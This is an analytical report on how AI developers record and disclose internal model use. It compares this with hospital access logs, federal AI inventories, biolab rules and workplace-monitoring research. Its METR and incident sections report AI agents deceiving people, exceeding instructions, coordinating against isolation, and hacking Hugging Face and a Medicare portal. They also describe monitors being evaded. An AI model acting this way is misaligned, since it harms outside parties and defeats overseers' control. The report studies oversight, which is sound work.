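Google DeepMind and Meta have promised less. Google DeepMind will consider high-risk internal uses when it assesses models that may be capable of stealth. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring a model's reasoning. Meta will regularly assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and, as appropriate, send the authorities a summary that draws on its monitoring. Neither commitment requires a record of who used which model.

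| Developer | What it records or checks | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full sessions of standard internal coding agents | The company, through alerts |
| Anthropic | Logs of critical development work, under a future system | AI systems that analyse them; no human readers specified |
| Google DeepMind | Models' reasoning in high-risk internal uses, if an assessment calls for it | Not specified |
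| Meta | Monitoring evidence about the risks of internal use | Authorities, in summary |
| Z.ai | All inputs and outputs, for at least 30 days | Not specified |

As the institute reports them, none of these commitments gives ordinary staff a right to read anything. OpenAI describes its monitor as running "privately", which suggests that colleagues can't browse each other's sessions. That is sensible for the text of sessions, but it doesn't explain why staff couldn't see a list of the models in use and their permitted uses.

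Developers disclose more about the work their models do. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. They also cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average. For an employee, these statements only confirm that staff use the models heavily. The companies seem comfortable publishing information that reflects well on their models, but a list of the people with access to a helpful-only version would not help sales.

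### METR's assessment of four companies

METR obtained more information from inside the companies than the survey did. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used those models. METR then assessed what the agents could do, whether they would try to do something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

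METR tested the agents on four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR based this conclusion partly on incidents the companies had reported to it privately, which a survey of public documents would not have found.

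METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

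The conclusion about hiding assumes the company is already investigating, so somebody first has to suspect something. Staff who compared recorded use with the company's total compute might be the first to suspect it, at least if the deployment was large.

METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, although the systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Part of the evidence came from David Rein, who attacked Anthropic's monitors while playing a misbehaving model. He got past them with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very difficult for current models to do the same, since they have to reason in writing to do hard tasks.

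METR drew a reasonable conclusion about AI agents, which were the subject of its test, but the result is less reassuring for a staff registry. Rein was standing in for a model, but he was a person with inside access. An executive who wants to evade the monitors can plan it in his head or on paper, where no monitor will see it. For a skilled human insider, the relevant finding is probably that modest effort was enough to defeat the monitors, though few executives would have Rein's technical skill.

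METR's independence has some limits. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. It also needs their cooperation to repeat the work. Still, its report shows that four competing developers were willing to show an outsider how they used their internal models, which weakens the argument that such information is too sensitive for anyone else to see. The companies could show their employees a summary of the same information.

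### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

The agents left plenty of records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's evidence of the agents' reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

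Recording the agents' conduct was therefore easier than recognising what it meant. A person reading one message or file a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 working days to read 70,000, though an automatic monitor could do it much faster. OpenAI's monitor covers "standard" internal coding agents, which may not include agents in a hacking test. If it excludes them, the agents whose job was to attack computers had less supervision than those fixing bugs. This is speculation about OpenAI, but it suggests that a registry entry should state which monitors cover a model and which uses they leave out.

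OpenAI's investigators could read the records afterwards, and so could METR at OpenAI's invitation. METR had planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI let it return twice to examine more data and run more experiments because the earlier data had limitations. Staff representatives would need a similar right to return with further questions, since even invited specialists didn't get everything they needed the first time.

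Neither the number of messages nor the later investigation is evidence that ordinary employees could have read anything during the attack. OpenAI announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, and it restricted employees' access to it. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but employees who wanted to know what had happened would then have to rely on records.

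A usage record like Tarnfield's would probably not have prevented the attack. It would have contained about 1,200 entries, each linked to the person responsible for the test and giving a true, permitted purpose such as "hacking evaluation". A representative who read the entries on 12 July would have seen what looked like any other large test, unless the record also noted that supposedly isolated agents were contacting outside computers.

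The record might have been more useful on 16 July, once Hugging Face had announced the attack. Any employee who could search it for large hacking tests between 11 and 13 July would have had a short list of people to ask, which might have cut the four-day delay to a day. But OpenAI may already have had such a list and spent the four days confirming its suspicion.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed an online portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

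| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' first access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI recognised its agents' role | 20 July | August |
| Time until recognition | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| Victim informed | Hugging Face disclosed the attack itself on 16 July | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access |

The dates imply that some trace of the access survived until August. They don't show whether OpenAI found it in its own logs or someone else's, or whether the logs held the agents' full reasoning or only a list of connections. They also don't show which employees could have read the logs in June.

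The delay shows that the survey's 30-day standard could be inadequate. A company that deleted the text of the agents' sessions after 30 days would have lost the text from 18 June on 18 July, at least two weeks before anyone knew to look for it. That company could still have met the survey's logging standard. OpenAI's retention period may have been longer.

Tarnfield would have the same weakness if it deleted session text after 30 days. In OpenAI's position in August, it would still have had its two-year usage records, which identify the person responsible for each agent, the model and the stated purpose, but it would have lost the text that explained what the agents were trying to do. Keeping agents' sessions for 90 days would have been enough in this case. Tarnfield could apply the longer period only to agents that work unattended and keep employees' own conversations on the shorter schedule.

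OpenAI also took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government after it learned of the access. It may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened. A record open to staff could reveal this sort of delay more easily than it could reveal the original access. If Tarnfield's log showed an open case about a government website, a representative could ask each week whether anyone had told the government, and the log would preserve her question and the answer.

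### Agents that disobey and executives who misuse agents

Both incidents concerned the conduct of AI agents rather than an executive secretly using a model for his own ends. They are therefore only indirect evidence about the misuse that a staff registry is mainly meant to expose.

Executive misuse could well take longer to recognise. Hugging Face had reason to investigate the attack on its own systems, and it announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If a chief executive spent three months using an unreleased model to plan how to outmanoeuvre his board, no outside company would have a break-in to discover. A monitor that looks for disobedient agents might also have nothing to flag, because the model would have obeyed its user throughout.

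Staff reading a usage record would have a better chance of recognising misuse by a colleague than an attack by AI agents. An engineer can't tell from a list of 1,200 test agents that 700 of them are attacking another company, but she might well notice that the chief executive has used 300 GPU-hours on a model his job doesn't require. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how much a staff-readable record would help with misuse by people. They are better evidence that a developer can store a lot of information about its models and still be slow to understand it.

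### Disclosures from October to December 2026

A possible case of a malicious human insider became public in October. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. The allegation supports the worry that a spy could read a registry open to thousands of employees. A spy on the staff may already have access to more valuable things than a list of models, so the case is not a reason to keep the records from everyone, but it does favour separate levels of access like Tarnfield's.

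Hashim and Irwin also reported that the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government body, had assigned one official to set up ways of reporting AI incidents. Such reporting could shorten delays like the 84-day one in the Medicare case, but the reports would presumably go to officials, not employees.

A more relevant change is that two developers have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI promised to do the same. By December, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluator, and Amodei had published a second essay describing steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

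Neither company has opened its records to staff by doing this. How much the evaluators could help employees depends on what they are allowed to read and whom they may tell. They could act as the independent auditor that a staff registry needs if they could see the usage records and compute bills as well as the models. With access to the models alone, they would be repeating METR's tests from inside the company.

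## Inventories and access records in hospitals, government and biological laboratories

Embedded evaluators may eventually show how well AI developers' records work. Until then, some of the best evidence comes from organisations that have kept similar records for years. Hospitals log who opens each patient's file, so they can test whether staff behave better after someone notices misuse. US government agencies have to list their uses of AI, and auditors have checked how complete the lists are. Laboratories that hold dangerous germs must keep an inventory of samples and a list of people approved for access, and government inspectors enforce both requirements.

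### Warning hospital staff who open patients' files

Hospital employees sometimes open the files of patients they aren't treating, for example to read about a relative or a colleague. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested whether a warning email would stop them from doing it again.

The study ran at one large academic medical centre from January to July 2018. The centre's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened a patient's record without permission and were not on the team treating that patient. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had seen them open a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. It did not email the other 225. The centre disciplined every offender, but only after the trial was over.

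| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Further violations involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

Jiang and colleagues call the warning 95% effective because the share of staff who reoffended was 95% lower in the warned group. The centre was monitoring both groups, so monitoring alone did not stop the 90 unwarned employees who reoffended, on average between three and four more times each. Most of the warned employees stopped once they knew the centre had noticed.

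This supports responding quickly to records more than opening them to colleagues, since the warning came from the employer. Tarnfield could similarly have its gateway email anyone whose session didn't fit the model's registry entry. The emails would be easy to send, but honest users would receive many of them if the check was crude.

The study has several weaknesses. Its title calls the trial nonrandomized, but the text says the centre "randomly selected" the employees it warned, without explaining how. The statistics paragraph describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which evidently belongs to a different paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for detecting this kind of snooping. None of these weaknesses could easily explain a gap between 2% and 40%, but a second trial at another hospital would make the result more convincing.

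It is also unclear why the email worked. Some employees may have feared for their jobs, while others may not have realised that they needed written permission to look up their mother's record. Almost all the repeat violations involved the same patient as the first, which fits either explanation. The count of repeat violations depends on what the monitoring system could detect, so a warned employee who borrowed a colleague's login would have appeared to stop.

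All 444 employees had already opened a file improperly at least once, so the trial can't show how many people never start because of monitoring. It also provides little evidence about people with a lot to gain, such as an executive who hoped to take control of a company, because reading a neighbour's test results is worth little compared with keeping a job.

Hospitals can also recognise misuse more easily. The monitoring system had a list of the people treating each patient and could flag anyone else who opened the patient's file. Tarnfield's access list could similarly flag a thirteenth person who tried to use Heron-4-H. But it would not flag misuse by the chief scientist, who is one of the 12 permitted users, just as the hospital's list would not flag a nurse on the treatment team who read a patient's file for gossip.

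### The proposal to show patients who had looked

Patients may recognise a suspicious name in the access records that a hospital's software wouldn't flag. US health privacy rules already required hospitals to track who opened electronic records, but hospitals didn't have to share this information with patients, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Change Proposed for Health Insurance Privacy Rule* (2011).

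The Department of Health and Human Services' *HIPAA Privacy Rule Accounting of Disclosures* (2011) would have let patients request an "access report" giving the date and time of each access to their records and the name of the person responsible. (HIPAA is the main US law on health privacy.) The report would have covered contractors as well as the hospital's own staff, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group. National Law Review noted that health plans, including those that employers run for their staff, would also have to provide these reports.

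The department hoped to make health organisations more accountable. A specialist quoted in Relias Media's *HIPAA Regulatory Alert* thought employees might snoop less if they knew that patients could request a report. The later email trial didn't test this prediction, because the hospital sent the warnings and patients were not involved.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) questioned the proposal's assumption that hospitals were already logging every user's access to the relevant records. It also suggested that hospitals should be careful about what their comments on the proposal revealed, presumably because a hospital that disclosed incomplete logs might be admitting that it was breaking the existing rules.

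A legal paper on Mondaq reported that many of the organisations that would have had to comply strongly opposed the proposal. Hospitals argued that their access logs were spread across many separate systems and would be expensive to combine, and that few patients would ask for the result. They also worried that a list of names could expose nurses and clerks to harassment by angry patients. In December 2018, the department said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

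A developer could avoid some of these problems. Tarnfield sends all requests to its models through one gateway, so it has far fewer logs to combine than a hospital with separate systems for pharmacy, radiology and billing. It also replaces most names with codes. But if it had promised staff a usage record before building the gateway, it could easily have had to produce records it didn't have, as the hospitals did.

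The proposal also included a useful idea about narrow requests. Davis Wright Tremaine gave the example of a patient who wants to know whether a neighbour who works at the hospital has viewed her records. The hospital could answer without listing everyone who had treated her. Similarly, Tarnfield could let any employee ask whether one of its 20 most senior managers had used a particular model since a particular date, and answer yes or no. That would tell ordinary staff more than a monthly total does and reveal nothing about the other users.

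Finding people with a reason to ask for a model's usage record would be harder. A patient cares about her own file and may know who is likely to have opened it, but nobody has that relationship with a model. If an executive used Heron-4 to look for compromising material on a board member, the board member would have the strongest reason to check. But his name would appear only in the text of the session, so he wouldn't find it in the usage record even if Tarnfield let him look. A developer therefore has to assign somebody to read the records, whereas a hospital could rely partly on patients to check their own.

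### Federal lists of AI uses

An executive order of December 2020 required US government agencies to prepare an inventory of their uses of AI every year, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 wrote the requirement into law. Each entry describes a use, such as sorting applications or analysing satellite images, and gives details such as how far the project has progressed.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined federal agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use they reported, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some entries didn't give the project's stage or whether the agency could release the information. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

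According to Federal News Network, federal agencies made 888 uses of AI public and withheld another 353, including some they considered sensitive. NASA reported 390 uses, more than any other agency, while three agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said they had none. Auditors also found duplicate entries in the inventories.

Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds* reports that agencies gave mostly mundane explanations for the problems in their inventories, such as staff errors, different interpretations of the instructions, and the expectation that a project would soon move to its next stage. A gap in a developer's registry would therefore be weak evidence that somebody was hiding a model. Staff would need to ask about the gap and see whether the company corrected it.

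The audit is better evidence of errors in the entries than of missing entries. An auditor reading an inventory can spot blank fields and duplicate entries, but not systems that nobody entered. The three agencies that reported no uses may have been accurate, but checking would have required comparing their answers with other evidence, such as software contracts or interviews with staff.

The list grew to more than 2,100 uses in its 2024 edition. Agencies were probably using more AI by then, but better reporting would also have made the list longer, so it's unclear from the growth how much of the original gap they closed.

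The inventories omit some of the most sensitive uses by design. GAO later chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI, which writes text or makes images, but reviewed only 11 inventories because the Department of Defense is exempt from submitting one. In the earlier inventory, agencies withheld 353 uses, over a quarter of the total. If Tarnfield's executives could withhold a quarter of its registry as sensitive, they could leave out ten of its 40 models, probably including a private model for the chief executive. It would be safer to show the staff representatives every model, even if the public or the whole workforce saw a shorter list.

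A federal inventory also depends on officials remembering to fill in a form. Tarnfield mostly avoids that weakness because its gateway refuses unlisted models.

Tarnfield's list is also easier to define than a federal agency's. Agencies have to decide what counts as AI and where one use ends and another begins. A developer knows that its models are AI, and each has its own fingerprint, although the many variants produced by fine-tuning cause some of the same confusion. The federal inventories also contain no usage records. A reader can learn that an agency uses AI to sort applications, but not which official used it on a given day or why.

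### Who may handle dangerous germs and toxins

The US government requires biological laboratories to keep much stricter records. It regulates "select agents and toxins", which include the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin. Stix and colleagues treat dangerous biological agents as one of the closest parallels to advanced AI, because harm from both could spread quickly, widely and irreversibly.

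eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* sets out the health department's rules, which form Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. With limited exemptions, a laboratory may not hold any of these agents without a certificate of registration. The certificate covers one site, particular agents and particular activities, and lasts for up to three years. The laboratory needs approval before it changes any of them.

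Each person also needs individual approval, which follows a security check and lasts for up to three years. The rules count a person as having access if they could gain possession of an agent, even if they never touch it. At Tarnfield, that definition would cover a storage administrator who could copy the weights of Heron-4-H but had never sent it a request. The list of 12 permitted users would then be incomplete, and staff who read it would underestimate how many colleagues could misuse the model.

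The security check also covers people who own or control a private laboratory, including managers and executives responsible for its biological agents. A developer's registry could similarly require the chief executive to get the same permission as everyone else. For laboratories, a government department grants permission, so executives can't approve themselves.

The required records resemble Tarnfield's quite closely.

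| Laboratory record | Nearest equivalent at Tarnfield |
|---|---|
| Each agent's name, strain, source and storage place | Registry entry |
| Current list of approved people | Access list |
| Who took an agent out of storage, when and for what purpose | Usage record |
| Who entered the laboratory, when and with which escort | Sign-ins at the gateway |
| Written explanation of any discrepancy | Owner's answer to a challenge |
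| Laboratory notebooks, which officials can request | Content log |

Laboratories must keep these records for three years, a year longer than Tarnfield keeps its usage records. They must also count all the affected stocks when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, when they move a collection, and after a theft or loss. Tarnfield could adopt the rule about departures. Whenever the owner of a restricted model left, someone would check the registry against the stored weights and the list of people with access to them.

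### What the inspectors find

The health and agriculture departments inspect the laboratories through the Federal Select Agent Program. Inspectors may arrive without warning and copy any relevant record. The program can suspend or revoke a registration, or refer a laboratory to investigators who may seek a fine.

At the end of 2024, the program covered 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. It carried out 196 inspections that year and reported that most organisations were complying with the rules. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred one organisation for investigation over its inventory and other records. An access list of named people is therefore manageable for roughly three times as many people as Tarnfield employs, at least when a government pays for the checks and can close a laboratory that ignores them.

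The program refused access to 18 people in 2024, mostly because of their immigration status or a criminal conviction. The security check is a search of electronic records, so an ambitious executive with a clean record would pass it.

Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory later recovered the missing material, and the program attributed the other eight cases to record-keeping problems, such as a scientist using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. The FBI still received notice of all nine, which gives scientists a good reason to keep their records up to date. A developer would probably respond much less strongly if two of its lists didn't match.

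A laboratory can report only the thefts it notices, so the absence of reported thefts does not show that none occurred. The program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* explains that laboratories may seal a box with security tape after checking its contents, but that inspectors can still require them to open it and count every vial. Like the hashes Tarnfield uses to reveal changes to its log, the tape cannot show what happened before it was applied.

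Counting also protects toxins better than it protects living organisms. If a laboratory has 500 milligrams of ricin and someone removes 100, the quantity no longer matches the record. But someone could take a trace of bacteria from a vial, return the vial to the freezer and grow more elsewhere, and the number of vials would stay the same. The rules require a record of the current amount of a toxin, but for living agents in long-term storage they put more weight on who moved the material and when. Records of who entered the room matter for both.

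Model weights are more like the bacteria, but even easier to copy. An engineer could duplicate them without opening a freezer or entering a guarded room, leaving the original unchanged. An inspector who found Heron-4-H where the registry listed it would still not know whether other copies existed. A developer therefore has to monitor the chips that might run a copy as well as the place where it stores the original.

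The government can exempt a weakened strain that poses no severe threat, but the full rules apply again if someone restores the strain's ability to cause disease. Tarnfield applies the same principle to AI models by requiring approval for variants that answer requests their parent model refuses.

The program reviewed and approved 960 changes to registrations in 2024, about four for each organisation. Tarnfield's researchers make 300 model variants a week, or more than 15,000 a year. No government office could review them all before anyone used them, so a government approval scheme would have to be limited to a few dangerous kinds of model.

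The speed of inspection would matter too. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business days to issue a final inspection report. Laboratories received urgent findings sooner, but there were only two that year. When government funding lapsed in the autumn, 19 reports missed the 30-day target. A month's delay may be tolerable for a freezer whose contents rarely change, but an AI developer could retrain and replace a model before the inspector finished the report.

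### What ordinary employees can see

Ordinary employees don't hold the main right of inspection in any of these systems. The 2011 health proposal would have given it to patients, so a nurse could have requested a report only as a patient. Anyone can read the public part of the federal AI inventories, but an agency's own staff have no special right to see the entries it withholds. In biological laboratories, government inspectors hold the main right to inspect records.

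The laboratory rules even restrict openness, since they require controlled access to records and direct laboratories to limit information about select agents to what people need for their jobs. Knowing which freezer holds the anthrax would help a thief. As with AI models, though, this risk is a better reason to keep the defences secret than to keep nearby staff from knowing what those defences protect.

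Employees still help enforce the laboratory rules. They can read the plan for responding to thefts, leaks and other emergencies, which the laboratory must keep in the workplace. People with approved access must immediately report any sign that somebody has altered the inventory or use records. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must also give staff a way to report concerns about a colleague's suitability, and staff there receive annual training in recognising insider threats.

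The rules also require laboratories to give staff the contact details of government hotlines for anonymous reports. A developer could do the same at almost no cost if a government office or another outside body agreed to answer the calls. But the laboratory hotlines received only one report in 2024, and no more than five in any year since 2015. That may be because laboratories have few serious problems, or because most employees never see the records that would reveal them.

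## What usage records cost staff in privacy

Usage records that let employees check on executives also let them check on each other. Tarnfield's staff start about 45,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them ordinary work by people who have done nothing wrong.

### What the records reveal

Even the access list, which reveals little about individuals, can prompt speculation when it changes. If one of Heron-4-H's ten testers disappears from the list mid-project, her colleagues may guess that she is ill, pregnant, suspended or about to resign.

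Months of start and end times in a usage record can reveal details of an employee's private life. An engineer whose sessions always stop before sunset on Fridays and resume on Sundays is probably religious. If someone drops from 15 sessions a day to four, the reason could be depression, a new baby or a job search. Readers can also misinterpret the record. For example, an engineer who leaves agents running overnight may appear to work through the night.

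The content log is much more personal. An employee might paste in a blood test result, ask how to care for a parent with dementia, or rehearse telling her husband that she wants to leave. She might also ask whether the company's safety claims are honest, how to organise a union, or whether the law would protect her if she reported her manager. The last three questions are the riskiest for her because her employer has a direct interest in the answers.

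Telling staff to ask personal questions on their own phones would only partly help. Someone preparing a complaint about Heron-4-H may need to work with confidential test results, which she can't safely paste into a public chatbot. The company's own assistant may be the only AI tool she can use for the complaint, and the company keeps logs of what staff ask it.

### Managers, colleagues and Meta's tracking programme

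Monitoring by managers and visibility to colleagues harm staff in different ways. A manager can use a record to refuse someone a promotion or dismiss them. Colleagues usually lack that power, but they can gossip, steal an idea or harass somebody whose working hours they know. A record open to all staff allows both kinds of harm, because managers can read it too.

Software that records staff at work can also capture their personal information. In April 2026, Meta began installing a tool on its US employees' computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to train AI agents. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews but allowed no opt-out on work laptops. Employees asked how Meta would avoid capturing their health and financial information, since the tool could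 record their activity in Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that anyone concerned might do best not to check personal email at work.

In June, Meta began letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta scales back internal mouse-tracking tech plan, citing staff concerns* (2026). Then an employee reported that the collected data was open to everyone at the company. The data included full prompts, private conversations and performance data, according to Paul and Singh's *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues*. Meta suspended the programme while it investigated, and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

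Meta had in effect accidentally opened part of a content log to its whole workforce. Its promise about performance reviews also became much harder to enforce once every manager could reach the data. Paul and Singh add that, according to a May Reuters report, the software was collecting more data than Meta first described and storing it unencrypted. Staff at a company with a usage record would therefore have good reason to want an outsider to check what the system collects and who can read the records.

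More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. The petitioners were about 2% of a workforce of roughly 80,000, but Meta was cutting a tenth of its jobs when the programme began, so signing may have felt risky. Some employees also feared they were training their own replacements. The petition is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react to a record of only who had used which model.

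### Studies of monitored workers

Most research on electronic monitoring is about employers watching workers, often in call centres. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 separate samples of people from 63 studies.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
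| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These effects are small, since a correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that roughly 54% of the monitored half had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the other half. The correlation with stress was higher in workplaces, at 0.16, and zero in laboratory experiments, where people may do a dull task for a few minutes before leaving.

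Counterproductive behaviour includes wasting company resources, working less than agreed and humiliating colleagues. Employers often install monitoring to reduce it, but the monitored workers showed slightly more of it. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people who feel distrusted may mistreat their employer in return. Or employers may monitor places where people already behave badly. Almost all the workplace studies compared existing groups or relied on surveys, so they can't show whether the monitoring or the behaviour came first.

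This result is discouraging for a scheme that relies on deterrence, but it doesn't rule one out. The studies counted minor misconduct reported by workers or their colleagues. An executive who plans to misuse a powerful model has very different motives from a clerk who browses the web at work. The hospital trial of warning emails, in which a prompt response to specific misuse had a large effect, is closer to the purpose of a usage record.

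How an employer uses the data seems to matter. When monitoring systems gave workers feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress, compared with −0.02 without feedback, and was also more strongly linked to lower job satisfaction. Monitoring combined with performance targets had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction, compared with −0.08 without targets, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. These comparisons rest on few studies, and half of all the studies date from 2009 or earlier, but they are still a reason for Tarnfield not to turn its usage records into weekly scores.

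Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions from 94 samples containing 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but they did find that it was associated with more stress. The two reviews probably draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement adds less evidence than it appears to. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, also found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively.

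*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) reports an experiment that made workers harder to see at a huge electronics factory in southern China, where managers had a clear view across the whole floor. Bernstein first placed three students on the assembly lines, and only three senior managers knew who they were. The students found that operators had worked out better ways of doing their jobs but hid them whenever a manager came near, and that line supporters acted as lookouts. Operators thought hiding an improvement took less effort than explaining it.

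For the experiment, Bernstein randomly chose two of about 16 lines that made USB data cards and had curtains put around them. Each line had a day shift and a night shift. Over the next five months, average output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other lines stayed at about 218. The gain was about 7% to 12%, depending on how he adjusted for differences between lines and days.

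The curtain hid the workers' methods but not their results. Engineers still tracked each line's output electronically, managers could walk in at any time, and workers inside could see their teammates work. The workers used this privacy to learn each other's jobs and try out ideas. They also moved the official whiteboard outside the curtain and kept smoothing its hourly figures, while a screen inside showed the real ones.

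Engineers who had to type a purpose for every model session might likewise enter whatever would raise the fewest questions. They might also avoid odd experiments that would be hard to explain to a reader from another department. But Bernstein's experiment covered only two lines of people doing repetitive manual work, and it was about productivity rather than misuse. Unlike an executive who hides a private model, a factory worker who hides a faster way to assemble a data card is helping her employer.

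None of these studies tested records that employees at an AI developer could read. Their main lesson for a registry is that people object less to a record with limited detail and a clear purpose than to constant observation by someone who judges their performance. It is unknown whether employees would mind a staff representative reading about them as much as they would mind a manager doing so.

### What European law allows

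The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows usage records, but it requires an employer to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, to collect only the data needed for it, and to delete the data when it is no longer necessary. It also forbids using the data later for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If Tarnfield records its Munich engineers' sessions to detect misuse of internal models, it probably can't lawfully give the records to managers who want to rank the engineers by output.

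The purpose a developer first gives for logging therefore limits how it can use the logs later. Suppose it told its European staff that it logged their sessions only because the AI might misbehave, which is the main concern of *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. It would then find it hard to justify using the same logs to discipline someone for slow work. If it also wanted to look for misuse by people, it would have to tell staff in advance.

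An employer's reasons must also be strong enough to justify the intrusion. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company dismissed an engineer after recording messages from his work account, including intimate ones to his fiancée. The company had banned personal use of its equipment, but the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. Those courts should have asked whether he knew about the monitoring in advance, how far it went, and whether the company could have achieved its aim less intrusively. The ruling applied the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the GDPR, but by the same criteria a usage record would be easier to justify than a content log that staff could browse.

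Under the GDPR, each employee can also ask for a copy of the personal data her employer holds about her, which the employer must usually provide within a month. A biosecurity tester could check her own usage records and have mistakes corrected. It is less clear whether she could find out who had read them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a former employee of a Finnish bank, who had also been its customer, asked for the names of staff who had looked at his customer data. The court said he was entitled to know when and why they had looked, but not their names, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively and the bank took its employees' rights into account.

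If Tarnfield's chief scientist asked who had been reading about his use of Heron-4-H, this ruling would probably help protect the staff representatives. But the court was considering employees who acted on the bank's instructions, and it might treat representatives who investigate their own bosses differently.

American employers face far fewer restrictions on monitoring their own systems than European ones. Platformer reports that European privacy and employment law kept Meta's tracking programme out of Europe. California has given employees of larger companies a right to see their own data since 2023, but the right doesn't stop a company from collecting it.

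German works councils have more power over workplace monitoring than any individual employee. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, unless a law or collective agreement already settles the matter. German courts read "designed" broadly, so the rule covers any technology that can monitor them, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with an impartial chair decides.

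This power has limits. In 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's objection to a company letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the company couldn't see the data in those accounts and so couldn't use it to monitor anyone. Tarnfield's gateway stores every session under an employee number, so its Munich council would almost certainly have a say. The council could insist on codes instead of names, a shorter retention period or a ban on using the records in appraisals.

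The council might also offer to agree quickly to the recording of Munich staff if its members could read the executives' records. It has only a weak legal claim to records of what the chief scientist does in California, but Tarnfield can't lawfully start recording in Munich until the council agrees or the committee decides the matter. The committee probably couldn't force Tarnfield to accept the offer, so the council's chances would depend on how much the company wanted to avoid a delay.

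### Codes, rounded times and delays

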